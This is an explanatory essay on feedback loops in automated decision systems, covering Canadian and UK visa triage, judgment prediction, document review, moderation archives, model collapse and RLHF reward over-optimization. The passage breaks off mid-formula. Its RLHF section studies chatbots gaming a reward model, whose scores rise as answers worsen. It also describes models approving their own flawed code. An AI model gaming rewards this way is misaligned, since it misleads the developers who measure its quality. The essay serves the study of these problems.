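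The model is a decision tree, which divides past files into smaller and smaller groups, one characteristic at a time. Suppose 400 of 1,000 past applicants had visited Canada before, and officers approved 396 of them, or 99%. If IRCC required an approval rate of at least 98%, "has visited before" could become a rule for automatic approval. If it required 99.5%, the software would have to divide the group further, perhaps by age or employment. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on released government documents, describes software that tries millions of combinations of characteristics and keeps the ones that reliably lead to the same outcome. IRCC keeps the resulting rules secret to prevent fraud.

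Nalbandian writes that the training data came from applications approved between 2015 and 2017. The data must also have included refusals, because a decision tree can't learn to tell approvals from refusals from approvals alone. Das and colleagues report that the National Research Council, a federal agency that reviewed the model, discussed how to handle the relatively small number of refusals.

The model rules sort files into three tiers. In Tier 1, which holds the simplest files, software approves the applicant's eligibility, and the officer who makes the final decision is told not to reconsider it unless something new turns up. Officers decide everything in Tiers 2 and 3, which hold files of medium and high complexity.

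Federal rules require such systems to have an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a risk score. Das and colleagues examined the assessment for this system, which scored level 2 of 4, or "moderate" impact. IRCC states in it that officers, who still make every refusal, do not know the sorting rules or see the system's analysis. IRCC rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system only sorts files and approves eligibility. This reasoning assumes that sorting does not affect officers' later decisions. The form leaves little room to examine that assumption, since only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long answer.

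The National Research Council suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. This may not have reduced accuracy much, since someone involved in the project told Nalbandian that an opaque model had performed only a little better.

### What the daily check can detect

Every day during the pilot, 10% of Tier 1 files went to officers for an ordinary review. The officers didn't know that software had already found these applicants eligible. From the launch until February 2020, their decisions matched the software's 99% of the time.

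This is a better test than comparing a model with its archive, because the verdicts are new and the officers can't defer to a result they haven't seen. It also suggests that automatic approval changes few verdicts by itself, since officers would have refused only about one in a hundred of these applicants.

However, the check covers only Tier 1, and triage also changes the mix of files left for officers. Suppose officers used to approve 80% of all applications, and 40% of applications now go to Tier 1. With the 10% sample mixed back in, officers fully review 64% of the files. By their old standards, they would approve about 69% of these. They now see a larger share of weak files, even though they aren't shown the tiers. If this makes them more suspicious, they may refuse some applicants in Tiers 2 and 3 whom they would once have approved. IRCC could test for this by giving some officers an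 unsorted mix of files and comparing their decisions on similar Tier 2 applicants with those of other officers.

IRCC trains officers not to refuse a file because it didn't receive automatic approval, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. Lawyers doubt that the full review is always thorough. One told New Canadian Media that internal IRCC figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. Another said applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them.

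Old prejudices can also affect who reaches Tier 1. Bellissimo (2022), in *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*, reminded a parliamentary committee that officers' decisions are the data behind the technology. The brief cites a report on focus groups of IRCC employees, which noted widespread internal references to certain African nations as "the dirty 30". If officers had refused too many eligible applicants from one country, the software would find fewer groups there with very high approval rates, so fewer applicants from that country would get automatic approval. IRCC's reviewers check the rules for discriminatory effects, but it is harder for them to notice that a fair rule is missing than to spot an unfair one.

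IRCC also tracks how visitors behave in Canada, and Bellissimo describes the use of data on "non-compliant" visitors in retraining. Such data can show that officers approved the wrong people but, like the New York bail records, not what the people they turned away would have done.

### Canada's newer tools

IRCC reported in 2022 that the system made eligibility assessments of simple files 87% faster. By then the department had updated the models for China and India and added a third for all other countries. All three were still in use in February 2026, according to the ministerial note. The department's strategy reports that this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications across several programs.

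A tool from 2023 instead looks for patterns in cases where officers confirmed that somebody had tried to misuse the system, for instance with forged documents. IRCC then uses the patterns to choose new applications for extra verification. The tool's output doesn't go directly to the officers deciding those applications, which should limit its influence on them. But officers can confirm a forgery only if somebody checks the document, so the tool will learn most about the kinds of applicants officers already checked.

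Recent changes in Canada have also made older decisions a worse guide. Singh (2025), in *Canada rejected 2.3 million visas in 2024; study permit refusals hit 52%*, reports that the refusal rate for temporary residents, including students, workers and tourists, rose from 35% in 2023 to 50% in 2024. Some of the rise may come from weaker applications, but some applicants who would have been approved in 2022 were probably refused in 2024.

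To avoid this problem, IRCC left all pre-2024 decisions out of the training data for its study permit extension tool. The student program had changed significantly in December 2023 and January 2024, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada’s New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). This discarded many labels that were still correct, but IRCC didn't have to identify them.

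The outlet also suggests that a mistake by this tool would probably just delay a routine file by sending it to an officer. The tool could also approve the eligibility of someone who doesn't qualify. The officer who makes the final decision can overturn that approval only if they notice the mistake.

### The UK's streaming tool

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a much blunter system from at least 2015. It rated every visa application green, amber or red, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). Nationality counted toward the rating, which officials received along with the file.

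The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a legal nonprofit. They argued that it was discriminatory and irrational, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains. Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* reports the allegation that the Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities, and that applicants with a red rating faced more scrutiny and were more likely to be refused. Those refusals helped to justify keeping a nationality on the list, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account from the charity's barristers.

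An example shows how this could happen even if the applicants were equally good. Countries A and B each have 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom officials ought to refuse. Country A is on the list, so officials look hard at its applicants. They catch 80 of the 100 and wrongly refuse 90 others, for a refusal rate of 17%. Officials look only briefly at Country B's applicants. They catch 50 and wrongly refuse 20, for a rate of 7%. If the list contains every country with a refusal rate above 10%, these rates keep A on it and B off.

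This loop can occur without machine learning if somebody updates a list from refusal statistics and forgets that the list helped produce them. Showing officials the rating makes the loop worse, because a red rating gives them a reason to expect a refusal before they have read the file. Canada's system avoids this more direct influence by hiding its analysis from officers.

On August 3, 2020, the Home Office wrote that it would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, which it intended to finish by October 30 at the latest. The letter, quoted in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* (2020), also promised assessments of the effects on equality and data protection. EIN reported that JCWI's legal director called this the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system. But the Home Office agreed to stop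 before the court had ruled, so no judge decided whether the tool was unlawful or how much it had influenced refusals.

Officials still had to divide up the work after the tool was gone. The Home Office processed more than 1.29 million visit visa applications in the first nine months of 2022. In *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*, the UK's borders and immigration inspectorate (ICIBI) called for better internal checks, focused on how applications were routed and on the quality of decisions.

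### Predicting court judgments

Before sorting cases by predicted outcome, a court would need to know how well a model can predict judgments the court hasn't made yet. Many published accuracy figures are for an easier task.

In 2020, Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling published *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*. The court hears complaints that a country has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers trained simple models on the text of past cases to predict whether the court had found a violation of each of nine articles of the convention. The models were right 75% of the time on average.

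That figure comes from training and test cases with overlapping years, so a model could learn from a 2015 judgment and then "predict" one from 2012. When the researchers trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, depending on the periods, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Random test cases are easier partly because similar complaints tend to arrive together. If twenty prisoners complain about the same overcrowded prison, a random split puts some of their cases in the training data and others in the test. A model can then do well by recognizing the prison. Later cases involve new prisons and new laws, and the court may also have changed how it reads the convention. The drop in accuracy doesn't show how much each change contributed, but anyone using such a model on pending cases would face all of them at once.

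Medvedeva and colleagues also gave the models only the judges' surnames, and the models were still right 65% of the time. The judge elected for the accused country normally sits on its cases, so a surname can reveal the country, and some countries lose much more often than others. The result therefore doesn't show that the outcome depends on who is judging. A court that used such a model for triage could end up sorting complaints by country, as the Home Office did with visas.

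A more basic problem is that the models read the facts of each case as the court set them out in its judgment. The court knows the result by the time it publishes the judgment, and may have given more space to the facts that support it. A lawyer with a pending case has no such summary. In *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (2023), Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and concluded that only about 7% really predicted court decisions. Visa models have less trouble with this, because applicants fill in their forms before an officer decides.

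Researchers can avoid the problem by using documents from before the judgment, such as the summary the European court publishes when it notifies a government of a complaint. The training data would still lack the many complaints that the court rejects earlier, so a model trained only on cases that reached judgment couldn't safely sort all incoming complaints.

Large language models may have read the judgments during training, so a fair test needs cases decided after the training data ended. Each new model needs another test with new cases.

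Even a fair test of prediction wouldn't show whether a model applies the law well. In *Judge AI*, published in 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. If the task had been to predict the judges' decisions, following precedent more closely would have lowered GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might behave differently.

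### Labels made for one lawsuit

Technology-assisted review, which lawyers use to sort documents, avoids much of this trouble. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. Lawyers read a sample of the documents and label each one relevant or irrelevant to the current case. A model learns from these labels and ranks the rest by likely relevance. The lawyers read from the top of the ranking, often retraining the model as they go, until few of the documents they reach are relevant.

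They then need to estimate recall, here the share of relevant documents they found. Say they have read 60,000 of 1,000,000 documents and found 40,000 relevant ones. They draw 2,000 of the remaining 940,000 at random and find 10 more. That is 0.5% of the sample, which suggests that they missed about 4,700 documents, so recall is

40,000/(40,000 + 4,700) ≈ 89%.

The sample contained only 10 relevant documents, so the true figure could plausibly be between 82% and 95%.

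Lawyers need this check because people are bad at guessing how much they have missed. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a keyword search system on about 40,000 documents from a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but sampling showed that they had found about 20%.

Models can also do better than people who read every document. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared technology-assisted review with manual review, using results from a public research competition. Average recall was about 77% with the technology and 59% without it, even though people using the technology read only about 2% of the documents. The comparison covered two of the stronger technology-assisted efforts, one of them Cormack's own, so an average law firm might not have done as well.

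The labels suit the task because lawyers who know the lawsuit make them for the question they are trying to answer. No label dates from a time when "relevant" meant something else. The whole collection is available from the start, so the lawyers can sample documents that the model ranked low. If the firm starts from scratch with a new model for the next lawsuit, this model's mistakes won't carry over.

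Fresh labels can still be wrong. If the lawyers misunderstand which documents count as relevant, they will make the same mistake when they check the sample, and the estimate of recall won't reveal it. They may also change their minds about relevance as they learn more about the case, much as participants in the EvalGen study changed their criteria while grading. Lawyers also have a motive to overlook documents that would hurt their client. The other side wants those documents found and can challenge the search in court, whereas a visa applicant usually can't even find out which tier their file was in.

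Labeling from scratch is worthwhile in a lawsuit because one set of labels serves for hundreds of thousands of documents. An immigration department couldn't do it for each applicant, but it could have officers decide a new random sample of files from every tier whenever it retrains its model. IRCC's daily check already produces fresh decisions for the applicants who were easiest to approve. IRCC still lacks fresh decisions on Tier 2 and Tier 3 files by officers whose caseloads include the easy cases.

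## How a model's decisions become its next training data

Once an automated reviewer is deployed, its decisions affect the archive that developers will use to train its successor. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts such loops by what the decision changes: who comes forward to be judged, what those people are like, what software can observe about them, the recorded outcome, or which cases enter the training data. An automated reviewer affects its successor's training data in four main ways: it selects what people review, its suggestions sway the human reviewers, its verdicts enter the archive as labels, and people adapt what they submit.

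### The model chooses what people review

If reviewers mostly see posts that the current model flags as suspicious, most new labels will be for posts like these. Pagan and colleagues call this an ML model feedback loop. It is the selective labels problem again, but now a model selects the posts, and each round of training can narrow the selection further.

The best-known analysis of this loop is *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which examines software that uses records of past crimes to decide where police should patrol. The paper models the software as an urn of balls, red for crimes recorded in area A and black for crimes recorded in area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

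Ensign and colleagues modeled predictive policing as an urn containing balls of two colors, one for area A and one for area B. A ball drawn at random decides which area the police patrol, and if they find a crime there, a ball of that area's color is added. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. The two areas should get almost equal numbers of patrols, but the researchers proved that B's share approaches 100%, because B gains balls slightly faster, which brings it more patrols, which find more crimes. If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a random value whose odds depend on the starting balls. With one ball of each color at the start, every split is equally likely.

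They also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using past police records to set the starting balls and estimates of drug use for the true crime rates. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported, with equal weight, kept the first area from getting every patrol but didn't fully correct the split. By the paper's formula, the first area would still get about 60%.

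Their correction discards a share of each area's records equal to its share of patrols. If officers go to A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. If crime rates are equal, A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 and B contributes 0.1 × 0.9, so both areas add records at the same rate. In simulations, this brought both the urn and PredPol, a commercial policing program, close to the right split, though PredPol's predictions stayed noisy. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they patrol. If they searched harder in one area, as UK visa officials did with applicants from listed countries, the correction would not remove the resulting bias.

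A moderation archive can avoid this runaway feedback if it records approvals as well as violations. The urn model counts only the crimes that patrols find and leaves out the patrols that find nothing. With approvals included, developers can calculate what share of the reviewed posts of each kind break the rules, such as 10% of one kind and 11% of another, even if people reviewed many more of one kind. The feedback can still occur if developers count unreviewed posts as acceptable, or if some kinds of post never reach a reviewer.

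A platform can also weight each label by the inverse of the post's chance of review. If it reviews every post that scores above 0.5 and one in a hundred of the rest, each label from the second group counts a hundred times. But weighting can't help with posts that had no chance of review, because they have no labels.

### Its suggestions sway the reviewer

A lender that considers a customer risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. Pagan and colleagues use this example to illustrate an "outcome feedback loop", in which a decision changes the result that later serves as a label. Something similar happens when a model marks a post "probably hate speech" and a reviewer removes it for that reason. The archive then records the removal as a human decision, even though the model influenced it.

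*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and chose which of seven themes applied. Some worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as text, as text labeled as AI-generated, or as highlighted options. Five workers labeled each excerpt under each of these conditions, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

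The workers followed GPT-4's suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the change, because workers failed simple comprehension checks about as often with help as without it. The aided workers also felt more confident, but they weren't faster. They took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for workers without suggestions, though they also had to rate the suggestions.

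When Schroeder and colleagues used the aided labels to test the models, the models' scores rose significantly. Suppose a model agrees with unaided reviewers on 60 of 100 posts. If reviewers who see its suggestions switch to its answer on half of the other 40, measured agreement rises to 80, although the model hasn't changed. Some of the switches may be improvements, because a suggestion can point out something a reviewer missed, but when a task has several reasonable answers, the labels alone aren't enough to tell how many. Professional moderators who know their rules well might resist suggestions more than these crowdworkers did.

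Feedback can also be biased against the model. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025) describes a tool for organizations that monitor Telegram channels. The tool shows a model's label beside each message and stores users' feedback in a growing "gold-standard" dataset. Users are more likely to respond when they disagree. If the model labels 90 of 100 messages correctly, and users mark eight of its ten errors but confirm only nine of its correct labels, it will appear from the feedback to be right 53% of the time.

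Reviewers can also consult a model without telling anyone. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in which between 33% and 46% of workers pasted in a language model's output instead of writing their own summaries. The experiment shows that paying a person for a label doesn't guarantee a human judgment. It doesn't show how many paid labelers now let a model choose their verdicts, because the measurement is more than three years old and people may be more tempted to hand over a writing task than a choice between two buttons.

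### Its verdicts become labels

Platforms often have too few human labels. Dmitriev and colleagues write that large moderation systems commonly train a newer model on an older model's decisions, treating them as correct. The newer model can then learn the older model's mistakes without any person repeating them.

A stored mistake can spread even without training. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. Facebook removed it 16 months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a human reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a matching bank, which stores a digital fingerprint of each image so that software can find and remove copies. Meta said two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank, so either two people made the same mistake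 or the safeguard failed.

Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of the appeals, or about 98%. The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the five who lost, because Meta kept the post down and cited a different rule. The successful appeals alerted Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board asked about it. Meta then reversed the remaining removals but didn't let the Board publish the total number.

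Reviewers decided nearly all the appeals correctly, but their decisions restored individual posts and left the original entry in the bank. If Meta had used the removals as training labels, one mistake would have appeared in the archive at least 215 times. A model could also have repeated the mistake on similar cartoons, whereas the bank matched only copies. Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find the causes of wrongful removals.

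Newer systems check verdicts before storing them. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a moderation system that decides new cases by comparing them with a library of old ones. Twenty senior moderators label the first cases, and in each round a random 10% get a double-blind review. The library then grows from the system's own moderation logs. A batch of cases can be added once agreement on the labels in a sample reaches 95%. A batch of 10,000 could therefore contain 500 wrong labels. Correct cases would usually outnumber the wrong ones in a comparison if the errors were scattered, but might not if the errors all concerned the same kind of post.

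Dmitriev and colleagues worked out how much harder learning becomes when a model can't tell correct labels from its own old answers. If posts have severities from 1 to 1,000 and a rule prohibits everything above some unknown level, a learner given only correct labels can find that level after about ten mistakes by guessing the middle of the remaining range each time. If some labels repeat the learner's earlier guesses, a false one can make it discard the half of the range that contains the level. In the worst case, every method then makes a number of mistakes proportional to the number of severity levels rather than to its logarithm.

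The best method for this example starts by allowing everything. It becomes stricter only when a post it would allow is labeled "violation". That label must be genuine, since every earlier version would also have allowed the post. However, the method may leave many violations up while it learns.

The worst case assumes an opponent who picks the most misleading posts and labels, and Dmitriev and colleagues note that real models rarely behave that way. The difficulty would disappear if the archive recorded which labels came from a model, because the learner could ignore those labels. A field for the source of each label is easy to add, but it wouldn't show when a reviewer had quietly followed the model's suggestion.

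### People adapt what they submit

Some students respond to a college's admission rules by learning more, and others by practicing for the test. Pagan and colleagues call both responses adversarial because people act strategically to get a better decision, but only learning more makes someone a stronger student. Similarly, a user whose post is removed may stop insulting people or may start spelling the insult differently. Either way, the platform's software will detect fewer insults.

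If a model gives low scores to posts that use a new spelling, few of them reach a reviewer. A developer who treats unreviewed posts as acceptable will then train the next model to allow them. Applicants can adapt too, which is one reason Canada's immigration department keeps its sorting rules secret.

Other users leave, as in Pagan and colleagues' example of speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers. If these speakers stop using it, the company collects fewer recordings of their accents, and the next version may work even worse for them. Users might also leave a platform that often mistakes their dialect for abuse.

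In one simulation, a platform recommended a video to the users it expected to like it, and the other users left. New users tended to come from whichever group was larger at the time. A group that began with 504 of the 1,000 users had 89 after 10,000 steps.

Feedback can also correct errors. In another simulation, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest in the video. It corrected this as it recorded clicks, because clicks revealed what users were interested in. A moderation archive improves in the same way only if some labels reflect independent judgment.

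### An illustration of how errors build up

A simple calculation shows why the share of human labels matters. Let b be the distance between a model and current human judgment, in points on some scale of strictness. Between one round of training and the next, human norms move away from the model by m points. A share a of the new training labels comes from the old model, and the rest comes from people. Training adds an error of d points. The next model's distance is then

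b(next) = a(b + m) + d.

The old model's labels are now b + m points from human judgment, while the new human labels are at zero, so the average label is a(b + m) points away. If a is below 1, the distance settles where b(next) equals b, at

b = (am + d)/(1 − a).

The table shows the results when m and d are both 1 point and the first model matches human judgment exactly.

| Share of labels from the old model | Distance after 3 rounds | Distance after 10 rounds | Final distance |
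|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 19 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 20.0 | No limit |

Increasing the share of labels that come from the model from half to nine-tenths makes the final distance more than six times as large. After three rounds, a developer who still collects 10% of the labels from people is hardly better off than one who collects none, and the benefit of that 10% appears only in later rounds.

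This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It leaves out, for example, that norms can move back toward the model and that training errors can cancel out. It also assumes that people's labels are correct and independent of the model. If half the labels come from the old model, and reviewers supply the other half but move 40% of the way toward its suggestions, the effective value of a is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the distance settles at about 5.7 points instead of 3.

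An average can also hide the worst cases. If a platform has equal numbers of English and Burmese posts, and people label all the English ones while a model labels all the Burmese ones, the platform would report that half its labels are human. The English model's distance from human judgment would settle at 1 point, while the distance for Burmese would grow without limit.

### Model collapse

Researchers have studied a similar problem, called model collapse, in models that generate text or images. When each model trains on its predecessor's output, quality gradually declines. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that performance on rare items deteriorates early. A moderation model might likewise lose its ability to recognize unusual violations while its average accuracy still looks fine.

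In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of stories, and used those to train the next model. The error grew with each round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept the originals and every later set in the training data.

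They proved a matching result for linear models. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, round i adds at most an amount proportional to 1/i², because its random errors are averaged with more and more other data. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is bounded. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports the same contrast for linear regression.

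This is good evidence against the idea that training on a model's output must eventually ruin the models, but accumulating data doesn't protect them completely. In an experiment with images of faces, the error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. The "original" children's stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment that used them shows the value of keeping the first dataset, not of human writing in particular. The proof also concerns random errors, and a mistake that every model makes in the same direction wouldn't average out.

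Keeping the original labels has a further drawback for an automated reviewer, because rule drift can make some of them wrong. Fresh human data, the other common remedy according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), can address both problems, but a small amount may not be enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion of real data doesn't stop collapse, and concludes that more human data is needed than earlier work implied.

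Developers can also filter what a model produces before training on it. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four small programming models on their own code for five rounds. Some runs used all the code, others used only code that passed a fixed outside check, and others used the quarter that the model itself rated best. Every model ended below its starting score with all three methods.

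Before repeated self-training, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 37% of the problems on one test. Afterward, it solved 4% with no filter on the training code, 10% when the code only had to compile, and 12% when the model selected its own code. On a second test, its score fell from 58% to 8%, 13% and 7%, respectively. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside checks, but self-selection gave the best final score on the first test for three of the four models. The results therefore support their warning about repeated self-training better than they support a ranking of the filters.

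Their theoretical argument against self-selection is that if a model accepts 90% of its good programs and 90% of its bad ones, the mixture stays the same, so the review does nothing. They observed something close to this in one case, where the model's approval of its own code rose while its test scores fell. Compiling is a test that doesn't get easier to pass as the model gets worse, but a program can compile without doing what somebody asked for.

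*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) proposes a stricter safeguard for software that sorts documents. The training data grow automatically from daily traffic, but each new version of the classifier must pass a fixed test before it replaces the old one. The paper warns that retraining can raise overall accuracy while worsening performance on an important class, and a good test should catch this. In terms of the calculation above, a fixed test guards against d but not m. After a rule change, the test would mark outdated answers as correct.

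### The lock-in hypothesis

The calculation also assumed that human judgment changes independently of the model. If reviewers gradually adopt the model's standards, the gap between their judgments and the model's shrinks, and a platform would count this as an improvement even if the standards were bad.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that something like this could happen to everyone who uses chatbots. A chatbot learns an opinion from its users and repeats it to them. They take this as independent support and become more confident, and the next chatbot learns from that confidence. The same evidence gets counted again in each round, until a false belief is very hard to dislodge.

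In their mathematical model, one chatbot and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. The chatbot gives each user's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group is certain to miss the truth, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 users, this happens once both weights are slightly above 0.1.

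How easily lock-in occurs depends on how the chatbot combines beliefs. In the model, the chatbot becomes more confident with every user it hears from. If it instead gave each of the 100 users a weight of 1/100, the left side would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require users to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to reduce their trust as a group gets larger, and that fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge work against lock-in.

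The researchers simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that summarized the group's opinions and reported them back. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and the same model played every part, so the result shows how lock-in could work rather than how likely it is.

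For evidence about real people, they analyzed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT. The diversity of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three version changes they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six estimates showed less diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant.

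Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Users may have moved particular tasks to another model, or something else may have changed at around the same time. Less variety in what people ask about also doesn't mean that they believe something false. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomized experiments to test whether chatbots cause the change, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.

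## Preference labels that outlive the models they were collected on

People usually finish supplying preference labels before a developer trains a chatbot with RLHF. They compare answers from an earlier version of the chatbot, and a reward model trained on their labels then scores the new version's answers in their place.

Because training pushes the chatbot toward high scores, its answers become less like the ones people compared. Suppose the labelers read answers of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one. The reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which was true in that range. If the chatbot then starts answering every question with 1,000 words, its scores can keep rising while its answers get worse. Researchers call this reward model over-optimization.

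### How far a chatbot can usefully move

The usual measure of how far a chatbot has moved from its starting point is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, it is

KL = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/P₀(y)),

where P₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, P(y) is the trained model's probability, and the sum covers every possible answer. Identical models have a KL divergence of zero. If only two answers are possible, and training raises the probability of the first from 50% to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

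In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of answers changes with this distance. Asking people about every new answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They could then score any new answer with the gold model and treat that score as the true reward.

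They used the smaller reward models in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the chatbot itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward R closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The true reward rises faster at first when α is larger, and over-optimization sets in sooner when β is larger. Both α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the curve for the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

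| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |

The peak is at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the slope, α − 2βd, equals zero. Picking the best of 22,000 answers gives a worse result than picking the best of 147, even though the reward model scores the winner higher. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

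One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, and the small reward model scored it almost four times as high as the sponge. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole. The gold model only stands in for human judgment, and even it scored the pothole answer slightly higher than the sponge.

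Gao and colleagues think the two coefficients reflect different faults. If a reward model's score were the true reward plus random noise, choosing the highest score would partly mean choosing answers whose noise happened to be high. If the noise had half the variance of the true reward and both were normally distributed, two-thirds of any gain in score would be a gain in true reward. The true reward would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

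Fresh labels help with the second fault. Under the reinforcement learning formula, training in k rounds, with new labels for each, adds βd ln k to the final reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a chatbot trained on a single set of labels peaks at a reward of 1.36. Covering the same distance d in two rounds, with new labels before the second, would give 2.30. This assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

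These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but later work supports the general pattern. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful distance depends on the number of labels. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most

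σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, moving further stops raising this limit at a KL divergence of about 7.6 with 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 with a million. Ten times as many labels therefore raise the maximum gain by only 14%.

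In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward grew in line with √(ln M), though ln M fitted almost as well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model again replaced human labelers. Since its labels reflect only one set of preferences, the experiments don't capture the disagreements between labelers that make ordinary reward models rank answers by Borda count.

### Reweighting old labels

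Two methods published in 2025 try to keep a reward model accurate without new labels. The first is off-policy corrected reward modeling, or OCRM, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, designed to give more weight to old pairs that the current chatbot might still write. The weight of a pair with answers A and B is

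w = [P(A)/P₀(A)] × [P(B)/P₀(B)].

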